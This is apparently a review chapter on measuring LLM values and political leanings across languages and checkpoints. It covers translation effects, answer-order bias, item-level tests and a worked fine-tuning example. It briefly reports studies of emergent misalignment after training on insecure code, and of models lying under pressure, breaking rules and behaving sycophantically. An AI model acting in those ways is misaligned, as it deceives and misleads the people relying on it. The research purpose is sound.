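*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) examined this with the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The questionnaire covers political opinions rather than Schwartz's values, but comparing its scores across languages raises the same problem. The researchers gave the official English, Spanish and French versions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large. They sent each statement in a separate request, with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly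 agree", and ran the whole questionnaire four times in each language.

Every answer carries a weight on the axis that its statement belongs to. The shift between Spanish and English is

shift = (1/c) Σ_j (w_j,Spanish − w_j,English)

where w_j is the average weight of a model's answers to statement j over the four runs, and c is 8 for the economic axis and 19.5 for the social one. A positive shift means that the model came out further to the right, or more authoritarian, than in English. The table gives each shift, followed in parentheses by its standard deviation over the four runs.

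| | Economic, Spanish | Economic, French | Social, Spanish | Social, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.13 (0.98) | 4.78 (1.09) | 0.64 (0.28) | 4.18 (0.57) |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 (0.38) | −0.94 (0.78) | −1.46 (0.19) | −2.41 (0.27) |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 (0.74) | −1.72 (0.44) | −0.58 (0.39) | −0.83 (0.52) |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 (0.53) | 0.31 (0.30) | −0.41 (0.40) | −0.63 (0.39) |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 (0.24) | −1.31 (0.32) | −1.21 (0.34) | −2.04 (0.38) |

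Many of the shifts are several times larger than the variation between runs, and they are also large compared with the differences between models. On the economic axis, switching to Spanish moved a model's score by 0.80 on average, ignoring direction, while two models answering in English were 0.575 apart on average.

A shift can be consistent from run to run and still depend on a handful of statements. To check this, Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of statements from the questionnaire and recalculated the shifts. Mistral Large's economic shift in French is about four times its standard deviation between runs. But the 95% range over the redrawn questionnaires went from −3.19 to 0.94, so with a somewhat different choice of statements, the model might have moved to the right in French.

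Levy Yeyati and colleagues use "non-invariance" to mean that the conclusions of a comparison change with the language or version of the questionnaire. They do not fit a factor model or claim to test measurement invariance in the statistical sense. Their main example is the ranking of five models, which form ten pairs. Four or five of those pairs changed order between English and either of the other two languages, depending on the axis. Two unrelated rankings would differ on five pairs on average, so the English ranking is almost no help in predicting the rankings in the other languages.

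Of these reversals in Spanish, the four on the economic axis are more convincing than the four on the social axis. The economic reversals all involve Mistral Large, which was the furthest right of the five models in English, by 0.78, and the furthest left in Spanish. The social reversals all occur among GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large, whose Spanish scores lie within 0.31 of one another, so another four runs could easily put them in a different order. Changing the language doesn't always reorder models, since Didenko and colleagues' ranking of eleven models hardly changed in Russian.

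The correlation between economic and social scores also differs by language. Across models and runs, it is 0.23 in English and 0.93 in French. The high French correlation is mostly due to GPT-3.5, which lies far from the other models on both axes in French. When each of the other four models' French scores are averaged, the correlation across those models is only 0.05.

### New translations and new wordings

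To test whether the official translations had caused the shifts, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the program DeepL to retranslate the English questionnaire into Spanish and French. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official translation. The researchers also reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by translating each version into German and back. The table shows the economic shift between Spanish and English in each case.

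| | Official versions | New Spanish translation | Both languages reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | 0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

The new translation gave broadly similar results. Of the 13 shifts that had held up when the researchers redrew the statements, 12 kept their sign and held up again. The correlations between the old and new shifts were 0.94 or higher, but they overstate the agreement because GPT-3.5's shifts are much larger than the rest. For the economic axis in French, leaving out GPT-3.5 lowers the correlation from above 0.98 to 0.85. Both sets of shifts also use the same English answers, so any quirk in those answers appears in both.

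Before looking at any answers, the researchers separately checked all 62 Spanish statements for changes in meaning and flagged ten (16%). These ten accounted for 17% of the total movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social one, only slightly more than their share of the statements. Leaving them out didn't reverse any of the robust shifts. Mistranslation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the shifts, although two competent translations can share a problem. If both use *seguridad* for "safety", comparing them won't reveal that the Spanish statement is broader.

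Rewording had a much larger effect. GPT-3.5's move to the right in Spanish disappeared, and three models that had hardly moved now shifted to the left. The English questionnaire probably caused much of this. Rewording it moved four of the models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right in English alone, enough to make their Spanish answers look left-wing by comparison. So whether a model looks more left-wing in Spanish can depend on how the English statements are phrased.

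A different questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, also showed differences between languages, but often in different models. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large moved to the economic left in Spanish, while GPT-3.5 did not move to the right as it had on the main test. Only Mistral Large shifted the same way on both tests. Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that a political score should be treated as a property of the model, language and questionnaire together, not of the model alone. The evidence supports this well for the size and direction of the shifts, but the broader classification was more stable. In the main test, 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language were left-wing and libertarian.

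### Answering habits and refusals

A model's answering habits can differ between languages. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to classify legal texts, once by choosing between two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and once by answering a yes/no question about the first option. In English, all five chose the second option more often when that meant answering "no". Four did so in Polish and three in German. With the yes/no question, GPT-4o chose the second option 70% more often in English but 24% less often in German.

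Braun interprets the English results as a bias towards the word "no", but the published counts better fit a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. When asked whether they disagreed with a classification, all five models said "yes" more often than their original choices implied. On Schwartz's questionnaire, which has no reverse-keyed items, such a tendency would lower all the English scores. But Braun used different legal texts for each language, so some of the difference between languages may come from the texts.

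*Plausible but Not Valid*, the audit of simulated survey respondents, comes closer to isolating the questionnaire's language. Models played the same 30 Lithuanian employees, once with the questions in Lithuanian and once in English. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between the languages, compared with 0.05 between two runs in the same language. The gap between languages ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.80 for a version of Grok. The answers in the two languages still correlated at 0.889, so items that scored high in one language mostly scored high in the other.

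The language of a prompt can raise some value scores and lower others. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. In Chinese, scores tended to be higher for purity, loyalty, authority and social dominance, and lower for fairness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Purity, loyalty, authority and fairness all come from the same moral questionnaire, which has no reverse-keyed items, so a general habit of agreeing would have raised all four. Fairness tended to fall, so the content of the items must have mattered. The results do not show whether the translations or the models' values differed.

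The models also failed to give a valid answer more often in English (17.16% of items) than in Chinese (9.48%), even after up to five attempts per item, and this was true of every model. The instructions invited models to answer "N/A" where an item had no stable equivalent for an AI, so many of these cases are probably not refusals on sensitive topics. Whatever the reason, a model's English and Chinese scores can cover different items. Kimi-K2 gave no valid answer to 34.06% of the English items and 6.45% of the Chinese ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, its average over all items could differ by up to 1.36 points in English and 0.26 in Chinese, depending on what the missing answers would have been.

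Each of the nine models had patterns in its answers that were recognisable in both languages. A classifier trained on the English answers identified which model had given a set of Chinese answers up to 78% of the time, and one trained on the Chinese answers identified the source of English answers up to 73% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. But this doesn't show that the models' values stayed the same, because a classifier could also recognise a model that avoids the ends of the scale or declines the same items in both languages.

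### Different values in different languages

Some language effects look like cultural differences. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in English and seven other languages with 21 questionnaires, divided into 112 subscales. On 43 subscales, scores in at least one language differed from the English scores by between 5% and 20.2% of the maximum score. The largest difference, about one point on a scale with a top rating of 5, was in Arabic, on a subscale about how far a person's self-worth depends on God's love. Arabic answers also showed 6.7% more interest in religious activities than English ones, and Japanese and Chinese answers were about 9% higher than English ones on the emotional side of perfectionism.

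These results are not enough to conclude that the models take on the values of Arabic speakers when they answer in Arabic. The two religious subscales fit this explanation better than a general habit of giving high ratings. But Xie and colleagues used machine translations and had two people check only a sample of them. In the count of 43, each subscale also had seven chances to show a large difference, one per language, so random variation alone would produce some large differences. To support the cultural explanation, a researcher would need to show that the differences match those between speakers of the languages, and that they appear in ordinary replies as well as in ratings.

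*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) tested models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on 239 statements from European voting advice sites, which help people find the party closest to their views. The models' overall political stance did not differ significantly between English and any of the other languages, although surveys find considerable differences between countries where these languages are spoken. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

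GPT-3.5, which moved furthest in French on the Political Compass, was one of the six models in this comparison, and its answers differed significantly between languages on at most two of eight policy issues. One reason may be that Weeber and colleagues reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement, which removes the effect of any tendency to say "strongly agree" more often in one language. They also averaged over several wordings. They had started with 15 models and kept only those that answered consistently when the wording changed, so the result excludes the least stable models.

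They then trained two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1-8B, on only English party manifestos to make their positions more left-wing or more right-wing. The models' stances moved by nearly the same amount in all five languages. This is evidence against the models having a separate set of political opinions for each language. It also suggests that the scales have similar units across languages. If the training changed the underlying opinion equally in every language, unequal loadings would have made some scores move further than others.

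The result is weaker evidence about whether the scales start from the same place. Suppose a model scores −5 in English and −3 in French, and the training raises both scores by 2. The 2-point gap remains, and it could still come from the translation, an answering habit or a real difference in opinion. In response to this study, Levy Yeyati and colleagues make the similar point that a training method whose effects carry over equally to all languages doesn't remove differences that other parts of the training have produced.

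### Testing items one by one

None of these studies tests individual items for differential item functioning, which requires comparing answers from respondents at the same latent level. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tests the items in two exams this way. One exam has 250 mathematics word problems in 11 languages, and the other has 400 general-knowledge questions in seven. About 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters took each exam, and each model counted as one respondent.

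Dhar and colleagues modeled the probability of a correct answer with the same kind of curve that Wachter and colleagues fitted to refusals, replacing a model's tendency to refuse with its ability. The simplest version sets every item's discrimination to 1, so items differ only in difficulty, b. Dhar and colleagues estimated the difficulties separately in each language, so each language has its own zero point. If the models do worse in Swahili, we cannot tell from the estimates alone whether the models are less able in Swahili or the Swahili questions are harder.

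To put the languages on one scale, they used anchor items, which they assumed to work the same way in every language. They ranked the items by difficulty in each language and chose as anchors the quarter whose ranks changed least. For mathematics, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test. In its basic form, the correction for item j is

corrected shift = (b_j,Swahili − b_j,English) − average shift of the anchors

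Suppose the anchors are on average 0.8 units harder in Swahili than in English, and one problem's difficulty rises from −0.5 to 1.5. The problem's corrected shift is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. A model with a 50% chance of solving it in English would have a 23% chance in Swahili, after allowing for the model's lower general ability in Swahili.

On average, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the general-knowledge items functioned differently than in English. The shares varied widely between languages. For general knowledge, the share was 21% in Spanish and 69% in Swahili, and without Swahili the average falls to about 24%. Averaged over both exams, the shifts changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points, and by 38 points for the items flagged as functioning differently.

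These figures concern difficulty only. Dhar and colleagues also fitted a version in which discrimination, the counterpart of a loading, varies between items. For mathematics, item rankings by difficulty correlated at 0.48 between two languages on average, but rankings by discrimination correlated at only 0.10. Imprecise estimates can't explain all of that low correlation, because discrimination rankings from two random halves of the models, within one language, correlated at 0.61. They did not test discrimination item by item because they could find no anchors with stable discrimination.

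Dhar and colleagues chose as anchors the items that looked most stable in the same data they then tested, which is the circularity that King and colleagues warned about in surveys of people. Stable ranks can also hide a change in difficulty. A very easy problem may stay near the bottom of the ranking in every language because there is little room below it.

Translation errors are harder to detect in value items than in mathematics problems. A translator can check that a mathematics problem still has the answer 84 in Swahili, and if strong models suddenly fail it, the translation is probably faulty. A security portrait has no correct rating, so a rise from 4 to 5 in Spanish could reflect a translated word with a broader meaning, a tendency to agree or a greater concern for security.

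Anchors are also harder to rely on in a value questionnaire than in the mathematics exam. In the exam, the correction attributes their average shift to the models' ability in Swahili. This is plausible because models generally learn from much less Swahili than English text, and a habit of agreeing would not help them solve word problems. On a value questionnaire, a habit of agreeing more in one language would raise scores on the anchors along with all the other items, and the correction would count the rise as a difference in values.

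Schwartz's questionnaire also offers far fewer items to choose anchors from. It has only three items per value, whereas a quarter of 250 problems provides 63 anchors. A researcher who suspects one of the three is left with two anchors, and if those two disagree, the researcher cannot tell from the ratings which one changed.

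## How could a claimed value shift be tested properly?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations, sees its benevolence score rise from 3.8 to 4.4, and claims that the training made the model more benevolent. Testing this claim takes planning, because several of the problems described so far can't be fixed after the answers have been collected.

The developer should first decide whether the claim concerns structure, association or level. "More benevolent" is a claim about level, so it needs scalar invariance, or at least evidence that unequal loadings and intercepts hardly affect the result. The developer should also say in advance how large a rise would matter, for instance 0.2 points, because with enough answers almost any difference is statistically significant.

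### Personas, controls and conditions

Personas are the most suitable respondents for comparing two checkpoints, and both checkpoints should play the same ones. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used this design to study models that start to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. They compared three versions of each of four models: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and one fine-tuned on secure code. Every version played the same 100 personas and rated 30 items from a moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each.

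The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers, compared with 73% for the version trained on insecure code and 48% for the version trained on secure code. More than half of the rise therefore also appeared with harmless data. None of the three versions made errors on a task that only required looking up a number in a table, so the change doesn't come from a general failure to follow the answer format. On a Big Five questionnaire, the secure-code version used the ends of the scale about as often as the original (27.1% and 29.8%).

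The developer therefore needs to give the same questionnaire that the claim is based on to a control checkpoint trained for just as long on unrelated text. If benevolence also rises by 0.2 in the control, that part of the rise is not due to the customer service training.

Each persona should answer every item in several wordings, with the answer options in both orders, and in more than one language if the claim isn't limited to English. With 300 personas, eight items, ten wordings, two orders and two checkpoints, this makes 96,000 answers, which is impractical for a human survey but feasible for a model. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that results on World Values Survey questions depended on whether models reasoned before answering and on whether the researcher sampled answers or always took the most probable one. Libovický recommends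 taking dozens of samples and checking whether the answers to different questions relate to one another as they do in people, because a model can match people's average answers without matching these relationships.

### How balancing the option order can hide a bias

Researchers often present the options in both orders and average the results. In *Value Portrait*, for example, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 models six prompts, three with the options reversed, then averaged the ratings and centred the scores. If a model always picked the first option on a six-point scale, its ratings would be 1 in one order and 6 in the other. Every item would average 3.5 and every centred value score would be 0, so the model would look perfectly balanced even though the items had no effect on its answers.

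Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that this happens in practice. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with two defensible options labelled A and B. Every model answered each dilemma 40 times, with the labels swapped half of the time. To measure how firmly a model takes sides, they used the index

extremity = average over items of 2|P − 0.5|

where P is the share of answers that favour one particular side. The index is 1 if a model always takes the same side on each dilemma and 0 if it splits its answers evenly on all of them.

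On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 tries with the original labels and in all 20 with the labels swapped. It chose each side half of the time, as a model with no preference would. Won and colleagues call this fixed choice of letter "position lock" and count an item as locked if a model's most common letter is the same in both orders. The table gives the extremity index and then the share of locked items for three ways of accessing the models.

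| | Usual client program | Direct connection | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34, 0.61 | 0.66, 0.39 | 0.64, 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48, 0.50 | 0.79, 0.28 | 0.67, 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06, 1.00 | not measurable | 0.63, 0.22 |

A model without any preference would appear locked on about 34% of the items by chance, so the first column is good evidence of a lock for Opus and DeepSeek but not for Sonnet. Won and colleagues conclude only that a low index can't be interpreted until the researcher has ruled out a lock. They don't claim that the answers with reasoning are the models' true preferences.

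Position lock could easily produce a false shift between checkpoints. Suppose both checkpoints choose the benevolent option 80% of the time on items where they aren't locked. On locked items, averaging the two orders gives 50%. If the first checkpoint is locked on 60% of the items, it chooses the benevolent option 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 62% of the time. If fine-tuning reduces the lock to 20% of the items, the figure rises to 74% with no change in preference. The developer should therefore compare the two orders before averaging them, and report the share of locked items at each checkpoint. Comparing only the items unlocked at both checkpoints avoids the problem, but those items may not represent the whole test.

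Both checkpoints also need to be tested with the same client program, system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) and reasoning settings. Opus refused to choose in 10.3% of its answers over the direct connection and never through the client. Adding a system prompt of the kind used for AI agents also stopped the refusals. With the same settings, Opus reasoned before 562 of 720 answers when the dilemmas were in English but only 150 of 717 when they were in Korean, so a difference between languages can partly reflect how often the model reasoned first.

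### An invented example with eight items

Suppose the developer has followed this plan with eight benevolence items, four of them reverse-keyed. Schwartz's questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, so the developer had to write those four. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* suggests an easier alternative, reversing the answer scale on half the items, but nobody has tested it. It might cancel a preference for high numbers, but it probably wouldn't remove a tendency to agree with any statement.

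All numbers in this example are invented. They are average ratings on a 1-to-6 scale over the same personas, wordings and option orders. The last column gives the rise after the scorer flips the reverse-keyed items.

| Item | Before | After | Rise after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stands by friends in trouble | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 2. Can be relied on by family | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 3. Always helps when asked | 3.4 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
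| 4. Responds to what others need | 3.3 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 5. Forgets friends who move away (reverse-keyed) | 3.2 | 3.3 | −0.1 |
| 6. Leaves relatives to cope alone (reverse-keyed) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 7. Breaks promises to friends (reverse-keyed) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 8. Ignores a friend's bad news (reverse-keyed) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Value score | 3.8 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

Items 3 and 4 account for 3.6 of the 4.8 points in the last column, or 75% of the rise. Without them, the score rises by only 0.2, from 3.95 to 4.15.

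But 0.2 is probably too low. The remaining six items include four reverse-keyed ones, so the shorter test is no longer balanced, and a growing tendency to agree would pull its score down. The developer can correct for this by working with the unflipped ratings. Let ΔF be the average change on the ordinary items and ΔR the average change on the reverse-keyed ones. If benevolence and agreement affect all the items equally strongly, then

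change in benevolence = (ΔF − ΔR)/2

change in agreement = (ΔF + ΔR)/2

With all eight items, ΔF is 1.2 and ΔR is 0, so both changes are 0.6. Without items 3 and 4, ΔF is 0.6 and both changes are 0.3.

The scalar test would fail here even with an extra latent variable for agreement, because no combination of changes in benevolence and agreement can raise some ordinary items by about 0.6 and others by 1.8. But the developer can't tell from the test which pair of items has drifted. If items 3 and 4 were sound and items 1 and 2 had drifted downwards, the rise in benevolence would be 0.9, and the model would fit about as well.

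To settle this, the developer could also have included twenty statements on various unrelated topics, solely to measure the tendency to agree. The reverse-keyed ratings didn't change on average, so an equal rise in benevolence must have cancelled any rise in the tendency to agree. Benevolence therefore rose if agreement with the unrelated statements rose, and stayed the same if that agreement didn't change.

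| Rise on unrelated statements | Rise in benevolence | Ordinary items that drifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0 | All four |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Items 3 and 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Items 1 and 2 |

If agreement with the unrelated statements rises by 0.3, the best estimate for the benevolence statements is also a rise of 0.3. This assumes that fine-tuning increased agreement equally on both kinds of statement.

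The estimate's margin of error should also cover the wordings as well as the personas. Suppose the personas alone give a standard error of 0.05, and the estimated rise has a standard deviation of 0.3 across the ten wordings. The wordings then add a standard error of 0.3/√10, or about 0.09. The combined standard error is about 0.11, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Narrowing that interval much further would take more wordings, because adding personas would have little effect.

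Refusals could matter just as much. If the fine-tuned checkpoint declined 5% of the ratings, the missing answers could shift its average score anywhere within a 0.25-point range, nearly as large as the estimated rise. The developer should report the refusal rate at each checkpoint and model refusals separately from the ratings.

The developer can then say that the score rose by 0.6 and that half of this comes from an extra rise on items 3 and 4, which are about responding to requests and needs. The evidence supports a rise in benevolence of only about 0.3 across these personas, minus any rise in the control checkpoint. The extra rise on items 3 and 4 may still reflect a real change, and it may matter more for a customer-service model, but the developer should report it as a change in attitudes to helping on request. To claim that the model's default answers also shifted, the developer would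 have to check that ratings without a persona changed in the same pattern.

### Which survey remedies carry over

Partial invariance carries over well to comparisons between checkpoints. The estimate of 0.3 is an example, because it allows only items 3 and 4 to have different intercepts at the two checkpoints. The EPC-interest also suits a claim about the size of a shift, because it estimates how much a result would change if one equality constraint were removed. But it can mislead when items drift together, because it considers one constraint at a time. In the example, freeing the intercept of either item 3 or item 4 alone lowers the estimated rise from 0.6 to 0.5, but freeing both lowers it to 0.3.

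Alignment is a poor choice for comparing two checkpoints because it works best with many groups that mostly share the same loadings and intercepts. In the example, it would estimate no change in benevolence. That solution fits the four reverse-keyed items almost exactly but implies that all four ordinary items drifted, because the standard method has no separate term for agreement. Intermediate checkpoints would provide more groups, each with several hundred personas. But if fine-tuning pushes the same items further in one direction at every step, the extra groups still won't mostly share the same parameters. This would also violate the assumption of approximate invariance that small differences cancel out.

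Anchoring vignettes are easier to use with models than with people, because a persona can rate dozens of fictional characters without getting tired. But fine-tuning may change how the model interprets the characters. After training on thousands of customer-service conversations, a checkpoint may classify daily visits to a sick father as ordinary service rather than devotion. Its ratings of the vignette would then fall, and the correction would wrongly attribute the drop to stricter use of the scale. If the two checkpoints rank the vignettes in a different order, that is a clear warning, but the problem may exist even when the order stays the same.

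Team translation works as well for models as for people. Cognitive interviews work less well for models, because a model's explanation of why it chose a 5 is only more text from the same checkpoint, and fine-tuning may have changed how the model explains its answers too.

### Planting a known change

Models also allow checks that are impossible with people. A developer can put the same respondent through every condition, since a saved checkpoint doesn't age, learn from the questionnaire or remember an earlier session. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies a causal theory of validity to language models. On this theory, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in it cause changes in the score. Developers can try to make copies of a model more benevolent, for example, and check whether their questionnaire scores change.

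Liu and colleagues tested a measure of opinions by training checkpoints on 11 known mixtures of two groups' survey answers. The agreement scores followed the mixtures, which is good evidence that they respond to the opinions in the training data. But on questions that the training didn't cover, the scores levelled off when one group dominated the mixture, so an increase in that group's share from 80% to 100% could go unnoticed.

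The effect of a planted change also depended on the training method and the checkpoint's earlier training. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought Llama checkpoints back to equal agreement with both parties, whatever their earlier leaning. With DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started. To calibrate a benevolence test, a developer should therefore use the same training method and starting checkpoint as the disputed run.

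*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses a design closer to the benevolence claim. It trains models towards one of Schwartz's ten values, using 594 descriptions of how people express them, and then tests the models on new survey questions and behavioural benchmarks. In the eight-item example, a developer could train a copy of the original checkpoint on varied stories about loyalty, care and dependability. If all four ordinary items then rose by similar amounts, the uneven rise after customer-service training would look even less like a general increase in benevolence. The developer could also train a second copy only to agree with statements about unrelated topics. This copy would be a negative control, because its corrected benevolence score should stay the same.

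The main weakness of such planted changes is that the developer knows what was in the training data but not what the model learned from it. Training on benevolent survey answers may teach a model to give benevolent survey answers and little else. A test that detects the change in survey answers perfectly could still miss a change in how the model treats people, or report one that never happened.

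### Checking against behaviour

The obvious way to test a claimed value shift is to look at the model's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations of such things as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04. When they saw the exact test items, the correlation rose to 0.24, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. The models' answers seem to reflect general knowledge about AI systems more than anything specific to themselves.

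Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they had been trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the new predictions partly described the model as it was before the training. The study tested predictions, not ratings of values, but a checkpoint's questionnaire answers could also match its earlier behaviour better than its current behaviour.

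Answers to more specific questions can correlate better with behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, answers to questions about a particular behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40 with that behaviour across three tasks when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions. This suggests that the models had partly been following their own earlier answers. A developer should therefore measure behaviour in new conversations, separate from the questionnaire.

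A model's behaviour in one setting also does not always predict its behaviour in another. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared nine models' behaviour across registers, the kinds of language used in different settings. Within a register, profiles from two halves of the test had an average correlation of 0.93, but correlations between registers ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. A fine-tuned model might therefore give kinder advice without becoming more considerate in other kinds of conversation. The developer should choose which behaviours to test before training and include some unrelated to customer service.

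The same scorer should rate both checkpoints' replies without knowing which checkpoint wrote them, because if each checkpoint scored its own, a change in scoring would look like a change in behaviour. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) tests a scorer, proposed by Maier and colleagues in 2024, that compares each reply numerically with example statements for every point on the scale. That scorer matched the intended rating in 65–67% of test cases, compared with 87% for Claude and 83% for GPT-4o. Vera Pichardo warns that the language models' errors varied less and tended in one direction. The smaller variation may partly reflect their greater accuracy, but the bias is a good reason to compare a sample of any automatic scores with human ratings.

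### Comparing what happens inside the model

A developer with access to the network can also compare its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Costa and Vicente did this for the three versions of Qwen3-235B. They gave each version 1,000 persona descriptions and recorded 4,096 numbers per description after each of the network's 94 layers. They then calculated the participation ratio,

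PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the activations along one independent direction. If the personas differ equally along ten directions and not at all along others, the ratio is 10. If nearly all the variation lies along one direction, it is close to 1. The ratio was lower for the version trained on insecure code than for the other two, most clearly in the last layers. The personas therefore differed along fewer directions inside the network, even though their average questionnaire answers had moved further apart. Costa and Vicente trained only one network per condition, however, so another run could give a somewhat different result.

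The ratio stays the same if the directions rotate or if every activation doubles, which makes it convenient for comparing networks but also means it can't show which directions relate to benevolence. A developer could look for such a direction in the first checkpoint by contrasting benevolent and selfish personas, then measure how far the second checkpoint has moved along it. This requires the direction to still represent benevolence after fine-tuning, which is again the assumption of measurement invariance, applied to activations. That assumption is more plausible for two checkpoints of one network than for separately trained models, whose activations have no shared coordinates and may differ in their number of dimensions.
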